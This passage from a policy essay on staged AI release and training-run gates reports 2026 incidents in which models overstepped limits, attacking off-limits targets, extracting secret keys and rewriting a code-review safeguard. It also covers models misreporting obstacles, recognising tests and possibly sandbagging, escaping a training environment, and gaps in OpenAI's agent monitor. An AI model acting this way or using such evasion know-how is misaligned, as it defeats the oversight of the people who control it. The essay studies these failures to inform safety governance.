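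| GPT-6 Astra | Restricted internal use, then a few organisations | Replayed tasks, boundary tests, outside testers | That safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | OpenAI | Advanced hacking functions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Not published | Not published | OpenAI | Any public release |

The pass mark is the weakest part of staged release. OpenAI defines fairly precisely when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, but not when those safeguards are good enough. Its leadership decides that, on advice from an internal safety group.

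On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the shelved GPT-6.1, to paying users and outside developers at the same time, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. According to the company's safety report, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That sounds close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The new model may well have been much better than GPT-6.1, but without a published pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether it improved enough or the company accepted a lower standard.

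### The evidence for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published a great deal about GPT-6 Astra. In the largest exercise, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had previously given to Codex, its coding tool. For each task, the researchers kept the earlier conversation fixed and had Astra produce a new final turn, then did the same with GPT-5.6 Sol. Another AI model simulated the responses of files, programs and websites, so no real system was at risk. An automated monitor graded each result for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Grade 4 covers acts that are part of a wider harmful plan.

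Astra got 34 flags at grade 3, or 0.063 per cent of tasks, and Sol got 73. Neither got a flag at grade 4. In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user asked it to look into duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live. Milder flags also fell, from 19.5 per cent of tasks for Sol to 13.6 per cent for Astra, although Astra searched for passwords and keys more often.

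The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to be luck, but the absolute rate is less reassuring at the scale of a public release. If users gave Astra a million such tasks a day (an invented figure), a rate of 0.063 per cent would mean about 630 serious overreaches daily. None of the 54,218 tasks produced a grade 4, but with 95 per cent confidence this rules out only rates above about one in 18,000, so there could still be about 55 a day at that volume.

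OpenAI regards the replay as evidence mainly about internal use, because public users set different tasks. The simulation was good but imperfect. A judging model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose Astra's replayed version 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it could not tell them apart.

Some of the fall in flags could also reflect misbehaviour that was harder to detect. The monitor relies partly on a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. This probably matters less at grade 3, because the monitor also checks the model's actions, and a deleted database is obvious without the reasoning. It matters more for less visible faults, such as deliberately doing poor work.

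The boundary tests put a model in front of a restriction and measured how often it tried to get round it.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning, such as "access denied" | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked off-limits systems during a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions left on a message board | 52% | 0% |

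OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model on them. It designed the third after July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a similar exercise. The researchers chose the hardest problems and included an easier but forbidden way to get the answer. Astra never used it and solved 1.3 per cent of the problems by permitted means.

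OpenAI reports Sol's result on that exercise as 56 per cent in *Path to Astra* and 48 per cent in the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The difference doesn't affect the comparison with zero, but published acceptance criteria would have made clear which version of the test counted.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the hacking exercise contained only two planted targets. OpenAI warns that the result does not show Astra would respect every boundary in real use. OpenAI expanded its discussion of these limitations on 9 September, six days after the release.

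Outside testers were more cautious. The UK's AI Security Institute simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, in some cases inventing fake identities to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions were more explicit, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered in its written reasoning what the exercise allowed, but still often went beyond it. It frequently asked the user for permission, and sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies.

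### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI model can develop similar behaviour without anyone intending it. If it was trained on many artificial tasks, it may learn to recognise the signs of one and behave differently when they appear.

Researchers look for signs that a model recognises a test by reading its chain of thought. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test 9.6 per cent of the time, against 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original records. OpenAI repeated its comparison using only the tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, and Astra still got about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. That is somewhat reassuring, but the check can't detect a model that recognises a test without saying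 so in its reasoning, and Astra could do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in about half of the samples. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra recognised tests so often and Apollo had so little time.

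The British institute had the opposite problem, because Astra misbehaved in its simulations. If the model attacked only because it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, the results would be weaker evidence of how it would treat real targets. The institute was still investigating when Astra was released. It noted that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking it.

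GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress, while an outside company, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model did worse than it could have on OpenAI's tests, consciously or not, because it sensed an evaluation, but different test questions could also explain the gap.

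AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, which strengthens the case for a real pilot. Users in a limited release bring genuine work, which contains fewer of the signs that reveal an artificial test. A developer can compare the model's behavior in the release with its behavior in the laboratory, and a large gap would be a reason to stop.

### Exact copies in changing hands

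Copies of a model are exact, so developers don't face problems like the altered tanks or badly repaired welds that undermined other pilots. Every user of a hosted model gets the same weights, including any flaws in them.

Copying a model is also nearly instant. The Army needed years to build another incinerator, and even the F-35 factory took time to deliver its aircraft. OpenAI could move Astra from a few organisations to millions of subscribers in days, with no construction period during which late pilot results could still arrive. A few days of limited use can show that a safeguard blocks ordinary work, but they provide very little evidence about rare harm. No physical constraint slows the expansion, so the developer has to slow it deliberately.

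People use copies of the same model in different ways. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a frontier model's capabilities depend on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the other systems it works with. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, comes with the caveat that results can change with the system around a model, for example if it has persistent memory. A pilot with one set-up may therefore underestimate what the same model can do with another.

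Users may also discover abilities long after a release. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues raised the score of a model OpenAI was already selling from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on a set of arithmetic problems by adding one short sentence telling it to think step by step. A plant can also have hazards its owner did not foresee, but an outsider cannot usually make it much more powerful by rewording an instruction.

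Restricting functions is a weaker barrier than withholding a model, because the capability is still in the weights. *Path to Astra* reports that in OpenAI's pre-launch tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prompts designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, up from 59 per cent for Sol. Other safeguards back up the refusals, including monitors that can stop a task. But attackers can keep trying, and one successful trick may work for everyone who learns it.

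A hosted model is easier to monitor and interrupt than a plant. The developer can record what the model does far more completely than Johnston Atoll's operators could record events inside a furnace. OpenAI monitors every public use in which Astra operates tools and can halt a task partway through. Some business customers want their data kept private, though, so they may resist the most complete logging.

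A developer can also withdraw a hosted model almost at once, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 returned for a set of American organisations that the government had approved. A law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

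Anthropic could shut off every user faster than it could sort them into groups. Any release that depends on admitting only the right people could face the same problem. Withdrawing a model also stops only future use. People still have the code it has written, and attackers still know about any flaws it has explained to them.

Once a model's weights are open, the developer can neither monitor the model nor switch it off, because people run it on their own machines. They can also strip out the safeguards. Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200 (*BadLlama*, 2023).

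Sharing a model's weights with a select group is hardly safer than publishing them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. The decision that matters therefore comes before the first release, as it does with a self-spreading gene drive.

A period of hosted access can still serve as a partial pilot for releasing open weights if somebody also tests what an attacker could do with the weights. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and judged that even this version fell short of the company's "High" level of danger. The test was sensible, but outsiders who have the weights for years may make the model more capable in these areas than the researchers did before release.

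### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. The developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model, but the Commission can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

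The code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further. Companies that sign it promise to set criteria for acceptable risk, to go ahead with a model only if it meets them, and to send the EU's AI Office a report by the time of release. The code also lists staged access as a possible safeguard, for example starting with vetted users and adding more as monitoring results come in. This is close to a scale-up gate, but it is optional, and so is signing the code. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Meta declined.

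California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish a report on each new frontier model before or when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state does not approve releases, but it can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. If a developer's framework required a model to meet a set standard in a pilot before full release, California could enforce that requirement. The developer could still change the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

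In May, OpenAI (2026) published such a framework to cover both the Californian law and the European code. It said its approach was based on its existing internal rules, under which it later classified Astra. The law therefore relies heavily on the gates that companies choose to set.

New York came closer to an outright ban on dangerous releases. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would still have judged the risk themselves before release, and the state could have sued afterwards if it disagreed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that replaced the ban with duties similar to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

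None of these laws requires a company to complete a limited release before a wider one, so skipping the preview and opening a new model to everyone on the first day would not in itself break them.

### Approval by a regulator

Drug companies already face this kind of requirement. In the United States, they usually test a new drug on a few dozen people, then up to several hundred, then several hundred to a few thousand. Each trial serves as a pilot for the next, larger one. Companies may not sell the drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the results and approved it.

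In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined whether FDA-style approval would work for frontier models. They were mostly sceptical of applying it to AI without major changes. Developers update their models and other companies build them into their own products, so it is hard to say what the regulator would approve, whereas a drug is a fixed compound. Drug trials also measure known kinds of harm in the people who take the drug. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms feared from AI, and those harms can fall on people who never used the model. They recommended first learning from lighter regulation and improving the tests.

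Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed phasing in regulatory approval. Companies would start by sharing their own safety results with the government, and independent bodies would then repeat and extend the tests. In time, a regulator could decide whether to authorise each potentially high-risk model, and could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training if the results were unsatisfactory. The rules would apply only above a threshold of training computation, which at the time was 10²⁶ calculations, to spare small developers the burden.

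Belfield's "release gate" relies on evaluations and does not require a limited release before a general one. This is closer to approving a reactor by analysis than by prototype. Given what OpenAI's testers found about models recognizing when they are being tested, I think a regulator would need both evaluations and a limited release.

The most common objection to staged release is that it causes delay. The FDA normally aims to review a new drug within ten months of accepting the application. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so several generations of models would come out during a review at the FDA's pace. Delay also harms people, as OpenAI argued in June, because network defenders go without tools while attackers look for flaws. But a regulator would need far less than ten months to examine a limited release, since the logs are available as it happens. The release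 could also give defenders access first, as Glasswing and Daybreak Blue were designed to do.

A more serious objection is that the tests may be weak. If a regulator approves a model on evidence that would not have met Apollo's standards, the public gets an unjustified official assurance and the developer gets some protection from blame. The regulator can reduce this danger by capping the number of users or tasks and raising the cap only after a clean record. This approach suits a hosted model because the developer can count every task.

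Large companies may also come to control the process. They have most of the expertise and all of the models, and they can afford approval costs that would stop a smaller rival. They may also fund the regulator, as drug companies do through fees that pay for much of the FDA's work on drugs. Conversely, political pressure could lead officials to block a release for reasons unrelated to safety. The order against Fable 5 came without any published test that the model had failed. Setting criteria in advance would protect against both risks, because a regulator would have to explain approving a model that missed them or blocking one that met them.

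A national pilot requirement does not bind developers abroad. Chinese companies publish strong models as open weights, and a user in California or Berlin can download them regardless of what American or European companies have agreed to. A rule that held back only hosted models would push some users towards open-weight models, which nobody can monitor or withdraw. Belfield would put pressure on foreign developers by denying advanced chips to countries that did not regulate frontier models to a common standard. That depends on a few countries continuing to control the supply of chips, and it would not affect weights already published.

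## Larger AI training runs and new training clusters

Rules on release cannot prevent harm a model does while its developer is still training or testing it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running inside OpenAI, and OpenAI traced the activity to a research model it had never meant to release. A gate can instead apply before a developer starts a larger training run or uses a new cluster.

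### Testing at fixed steps in computing power

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities whenever "effective compute" rose fourfold, including during training runs, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the amount of calculation a model would have needed without recent improvements in training methods, so a developer that doubles its training efficiency doubles its effective compute on the same chips. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, a draft published that December, called for tests at every doubling. Over a 64-fold rise, Anthropic's fourfold threshold would trigger three rounds of tests and OpenAI's twofold threshold would trigger six.

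Anthropic also allowed a margin for error. It wanted its tests to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. If a model passed, its effective compute could increase fourfold before the next test, and it would still need 1.5 times as much to reach that level.

Both companies attached consequences to the results, so each model in effect became the pilot for the next. Anthropic pledged to pause scaling if its safeguards fell behind its models. OpenAI set one level of risk above which it would not release a model and a higher one above which it would not develop the model further. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, welcomed this separation.

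The margin worked only if abilities grew fairly smoothly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that language models become much better at picking up patterns from the text in front of them between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (fragments of words) of training, a single doubling. This improvement comes very early in training, and a dangerous ability might not appear so abruptly, but the finding favoured OpenAI's shorter interval.

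Effective compute also became a poorer guide as developers got more of their progress from reinforcement learning (RL) and from connecting models to tools. In October 2024 Anthropic added six months' worth of such improvements as a second trigger for a full assessment. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its draft with rules based on what a model can do. Under these rules, a "High" model needs safeguards before release, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development.

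The third version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and centred on published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor reported that it dropped the pledge to pause, and that Anthropic would now stop for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. One reason for the change is that a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But developers are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, when the new policy no longer requires a pause.

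### OpenAI's two pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its strongest models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It then decided case by case which work could resume. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold while the company did smaller training runs to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment.

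This had the basic structure of a scale-up gate, with the smaller runs as the pilot and the large run as the expansion. But OpenAI did not say what result the smaller runs had to achieve. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The announcement named no outside body that had checked the decision. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at the time.

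The second pause began 23 days after that restart. A research model found a configuration error in its closed training environment and used it to reach an outside chatbot. NDTV dates this to 2 September, but OpenAI's post of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives 20 September. According to The Tribune, OpenAI said training resumed 11 days after the pause began, which fits only the later date.

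During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its training systems. It had already cut most of the systems' connections to the internet, keeping a few for jobs such as logging. The agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also escaped from virtual machines, the software that separates one task from another, and found hidden ways to communicate.

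OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed RL training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company disclosed the restart on 23 October. Models in training now use a stored copy of parts of the web. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that a model in development may not have finished its safety training, so the company cannot rely on the model to behave well.

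OpenAI came closest to stating a pass mark in the same announcement, where it said its tests had found no online route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from the company's monitors. The word "trivially" is imprecise, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company chose this standard before or after seeing the results. OpenAI intends to keep training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* pointed out that the company did not explain what those safeguards would look like.

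The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) handled a similar problem more openly. In August it paused its riskiest tests after its own agents had acted against real people during a hacking evaluation. It named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of its test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made all three and could resume most of its work. The institute judged its own compliance, and a change is easier to mark as done than a measured result, but readers could at least compare what it had promised with what it did.

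### What outsiders checked

METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study risks from AI, each sent a researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could read internal code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. Rein and Kaufman (2026) published a summary, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, on 22 October. They examined the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, not the changes OpenAI was then making, so their review cannot be used to support either restart.

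The monitor is an AI model that reviews what OpenAI's internal agents do and passes suspicious cases to people. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports the reviewers' estimate that 75 to 94 per cent of the work by agents based on the strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the figure was 99.2 per cent. But from May to July, the monitor missed about a tenth of that eligible work because of a gap in how it handled long tasks, so it covered roughly 89 per cent of the Codex agents' work. OpenAI's staff had noticed the gap before the reviewers arrived and closed it during the visit.

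The reviewers also found ways an agent could have hidden hundreds of its actions, or acted with all the permissions of its user. They could not determine whether any agent had exploited the way the monitor worked to delay being checked. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

Constantin and OpenAI gave different impressions of whether monitoring covered RL training runs, the point that matters most for a gate on training. According to Constantin, the monitor did not cover these runs when the review began. OpenAI wrote in August that its monitoring had focused especially on internal deployments and frontier RL runs. They may have been describing different monitors. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all RL training that uses tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

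OpenAI received a 61-page report, but under the terms of the visit, the two groups could publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Later agreements were better, including those OpenAI signed on 16 November with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. Its work will include examining whether training rewarded models for undermining their overseers and whether any model tried to do so during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat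 Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. The published terms do not let any assessor stop a training run, just as the Pentagon's test director can report on a weapon but cannot reject it.

### What small runs predict

OpenAI's August plan used small runs to decide whether a large one was safe. Small runs predict one quantity very well. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted it with the formula

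*L* = 1.69 + 406 / *N*⁰·³⁴ + 411 / *D*⁰·²⁸

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. If the developer divides extra computation well between parameters and tokens, each tenfold increase cuts the rest of the loss by about 30 per cent. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had used a similar curve to predict the final loss of GPT-4, from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation.

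But loss is an average over a great deal of text, so an ability that matters for safety may hardly affect it. Success on a long task can also rise suddenly while the underlying skill improves gradually. Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps that succeed independently, and all of them have to work.

| Chance that each step works | Chance that all 20 work |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
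| 99% | 82% |

A tester who counts only complete break-ins might find almost no threat from a small model and then a serious one from the next. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent leaps in ability come from such all-or-nothing scoring. Measuring each step of a break-in would reveal the danger earlier, provided that the tester knows which steps to measure.

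The best recent evidence that training results can be predicted comes from RL itself. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to compare training recipes. With a stable recipe, they could forecast the later scores of a 100,000-chip-hour run from its earlier part. This is encouraging for developers that want to predict how good a model will become at the kind of problem it is practising, but it is much less useful for predicting what else the model will learn.

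However, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined earlier data on how performance on particular tasks changes as loss falls, and found the simple trend that developers hope for in only 39 per cent of cases. Small changes in the experiment, such as using different test data, could make the trend disappear.

Misbehaviour is harder still to forecast, because researchers may not know what to look for. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave malicious answers, including that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues later reproduced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. A small pilot could therefore have revealed the problem, but only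 if somebody had thought to test for it.

At OpenAI in 2026, new models misbehaved in ways their predecessors had not, and good results from one model did not carry over even to its immediate successor. OpenAI reported that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into the limits of a closed environment, while a newer one, built to work for long periods, often kept trying and looked for ways around the limits. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz cites the company's head of safety systems, who told the Wall Street Journal that the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra had also done worse on alignment tests than GPT-6 Astra.

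Given these cases, a clean small run is only a weak reason to go ahead, though a failed one is a good reason to stop. A gate on training therefore also needs tests during the large run. Developers already save copies of a model's parameters during training, so they could pause at, say, 10, 25 and 50 per cent of the planned computation and test the latest copy, much as a reactor crew pauses at each power level. Pausing an AI run is easier than pausing a reactor, because the saved copy does not decay and the chips can do other work in the meantime.

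### Safety cases before a run continues

OpenAI proposed a more formal check three days before it resumed training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, "an aspirational north star".

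The documents would cover three layers of protection. Alignment training should avoid rewarding a model for cheating. Containment should limit what the model can reach, and monitoring should catch what gets past the other two. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should keep records that nobody can alter, track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which this recognition would block further progress. Such thresholds could become acceptance criteria once they are given numbers. The guidelines apply only to RL training, not to the use of finished models.

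Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI would review a case:

1. The team responsible for the run writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent, looking for holes and giving a separate estimate of the risk, and the first team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review both. Each of them can veto the run.
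4. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time during the run, training pauses automatically.
5. If somebody discovers a flaw that undermines the case, the company has a plan ready for stopping every run that relies on it.

Individual vetoes improve on a majority vote because one worried executive can stop a run. However, all the reviewers work for OpenAI, which pays for every delay. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's safety committee, would get access to the documents. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI said that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external use. It also said that its advisory group and board committee "may" review or oversee these decisions, so the document does not require them to.

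Other industries have found that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, prepared mainly by its manufacturer, BAE Systems. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been in service for three decades, and they missed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible defence against such complacency, as long as whoever writes it has enough time and access to find real faults.

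Developers also have less knowledge on which to base a safety argument for AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls for rethinking the foundations of frontier safety cases and points to the long use of safety cases in safety-critical industries. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in January 2025 that if powerful AI arrives soon, companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that give high assurance, because the science will not be ready and they will be unable to wait because of competition. Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI's plan would be enough but thinks that carrying out all of it would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice.

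A safety case works best when it organises evidence that a training run must produce anyway. A developer that can choose both the argument and the evidence can always find a case for continuing. A rule could require some fixed results in every safety case, such as the monitor catching a minimum share of planted violations, and let the developer argue the rest.

By December OpenAI wanted other companies to accept similar checks. According to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards each time their models cross an agreed capability threshold. One measure of capability would be perplexity, which is calculated from loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if ten tokens were equally likely. The proposal would bring back the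 stepwise testing of 2023 with a shared measure, but it leaves open the thresholds and what a developer must do to pass.

### What a pilot cluster could verify

New clusters suit a different kind of gate, because many possible failures come from the building, the network and the software rather than from any one model. A company often uses the same design at several sites, so testing one thoroughly can teach it a good deal about the others.

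Isolation is the most obvious thing to test. OpenAI's agents found their escape routes within days, which suggests that a pilot cluster could expose many of the same weaknesses before the company copied them elsewhere. However, isolation that contains today's strongest model may not contain the next one, so the owner has to repeat the test as models improve.

Monitoring is easier to measure. Testers can plant forbidden actions among ordinary ones, count how many the monitor catches, and time the response. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff are supposed to pause the work if they cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computation it covers. A pilot could check all three figures under a realistic load.

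Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any safeguards, so a pilot should also include attempts to steal the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways of stealing weights and proposes five levels of security, the highest of which should stop most attacks by the most capable states. One simple protection is to limit how much data can leave the building over the network. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If only 2 gigabytes can leave each day, a thief would need 500 days to copy it. Compression would shorten this, and carrying out a disk would avoid the limit altogether.

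Drills can show whether staff can quickly stop every job, including jobs that agents have started on other machines. Inspectors can also check the chips in the building against delivery records, and electricity use against the work the owner declares. A discrepancy may mean someone has moved chips or is running an undeclared training job.

None of these tests shows how a future model will behave. A cluster can keep perfect records and shut down quickly while training a model that lies to its users. The pilot at Johnston Atoll had the same limitation for munitions not yet burned, but the Army at least had a complete list of them.

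### Licensing and capping clusters

Governments have so far done little about training clusters beyond requesting information. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any cluster that could exceed 10²⁰ operations a second, the theoretical maximum of about 100,000 of the H100 chips Nvidia then sold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) would require a licence to run a large cluster and another to train a model above a set size. The two support each other, because limiting a cluster's speed gives inspectors more time to notice a training run that breaks the rules. At 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, a cluster at Biden's reporting threshold needs about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so its owner could break a limit on training within a month. Capping the cluster at a tenth of that speed would stretch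 this to almost ten months.

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, makes the strictest proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out the team's draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, far below those behind current frontier models, and monitor runs above 10²². Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

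The treaty's limit would be called a moratorium if it applied to other technologies, since the treaty specifies no pilot whose success would raise it. MIRI's researchers intend this because they doubt that anyone yet knows how to test whether a superintelligent system is safe. Readers who think partial tests can justify small increases will find the limit far too low.

The most serious technical objection is that a fixed cap on computation weakens as training methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, after four years, a run at the limit in MIRI's draft could match one that would take 64 times as much computation today. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that most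 of the gains depended on scale and that small models had improved much more slowly. If so, a tight cap would remain effective for longer than the first estimate implies. MIRI's draft would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, but such research is much harder to police than a data center.

Companies could also spread a run over many sites. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 groups of eight chips on three continents. Each group was small enough to escape registration under the MIRI draft, but the whole run took about 6 × 10²² operations and would have needed monitoring. The draft would ban runs at least 17 times as large. Hiding a run that large among small sites is possible in principle, but it would take much more time or many more chips, which someone would have to buy. Rules should therefore count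 all the computation in a run, wherever it takes place.

Foreign rivals pose a harder problem, because if one country delays its clusters and another does not, the first may lose its lead without making anyone safer. Belfield proposed denying advanced chips to countries that refuse common rules, while MIRI relies on a coalition strong enough to enforce the treaty on everyone. Both approaches require governments to be able to see each other's clusters. A verified pilot could help with that even without a treaty, because it would show which inspection methods work without exposing a company's secrets.

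### The Johnston Atoll clause rewritten for clusters

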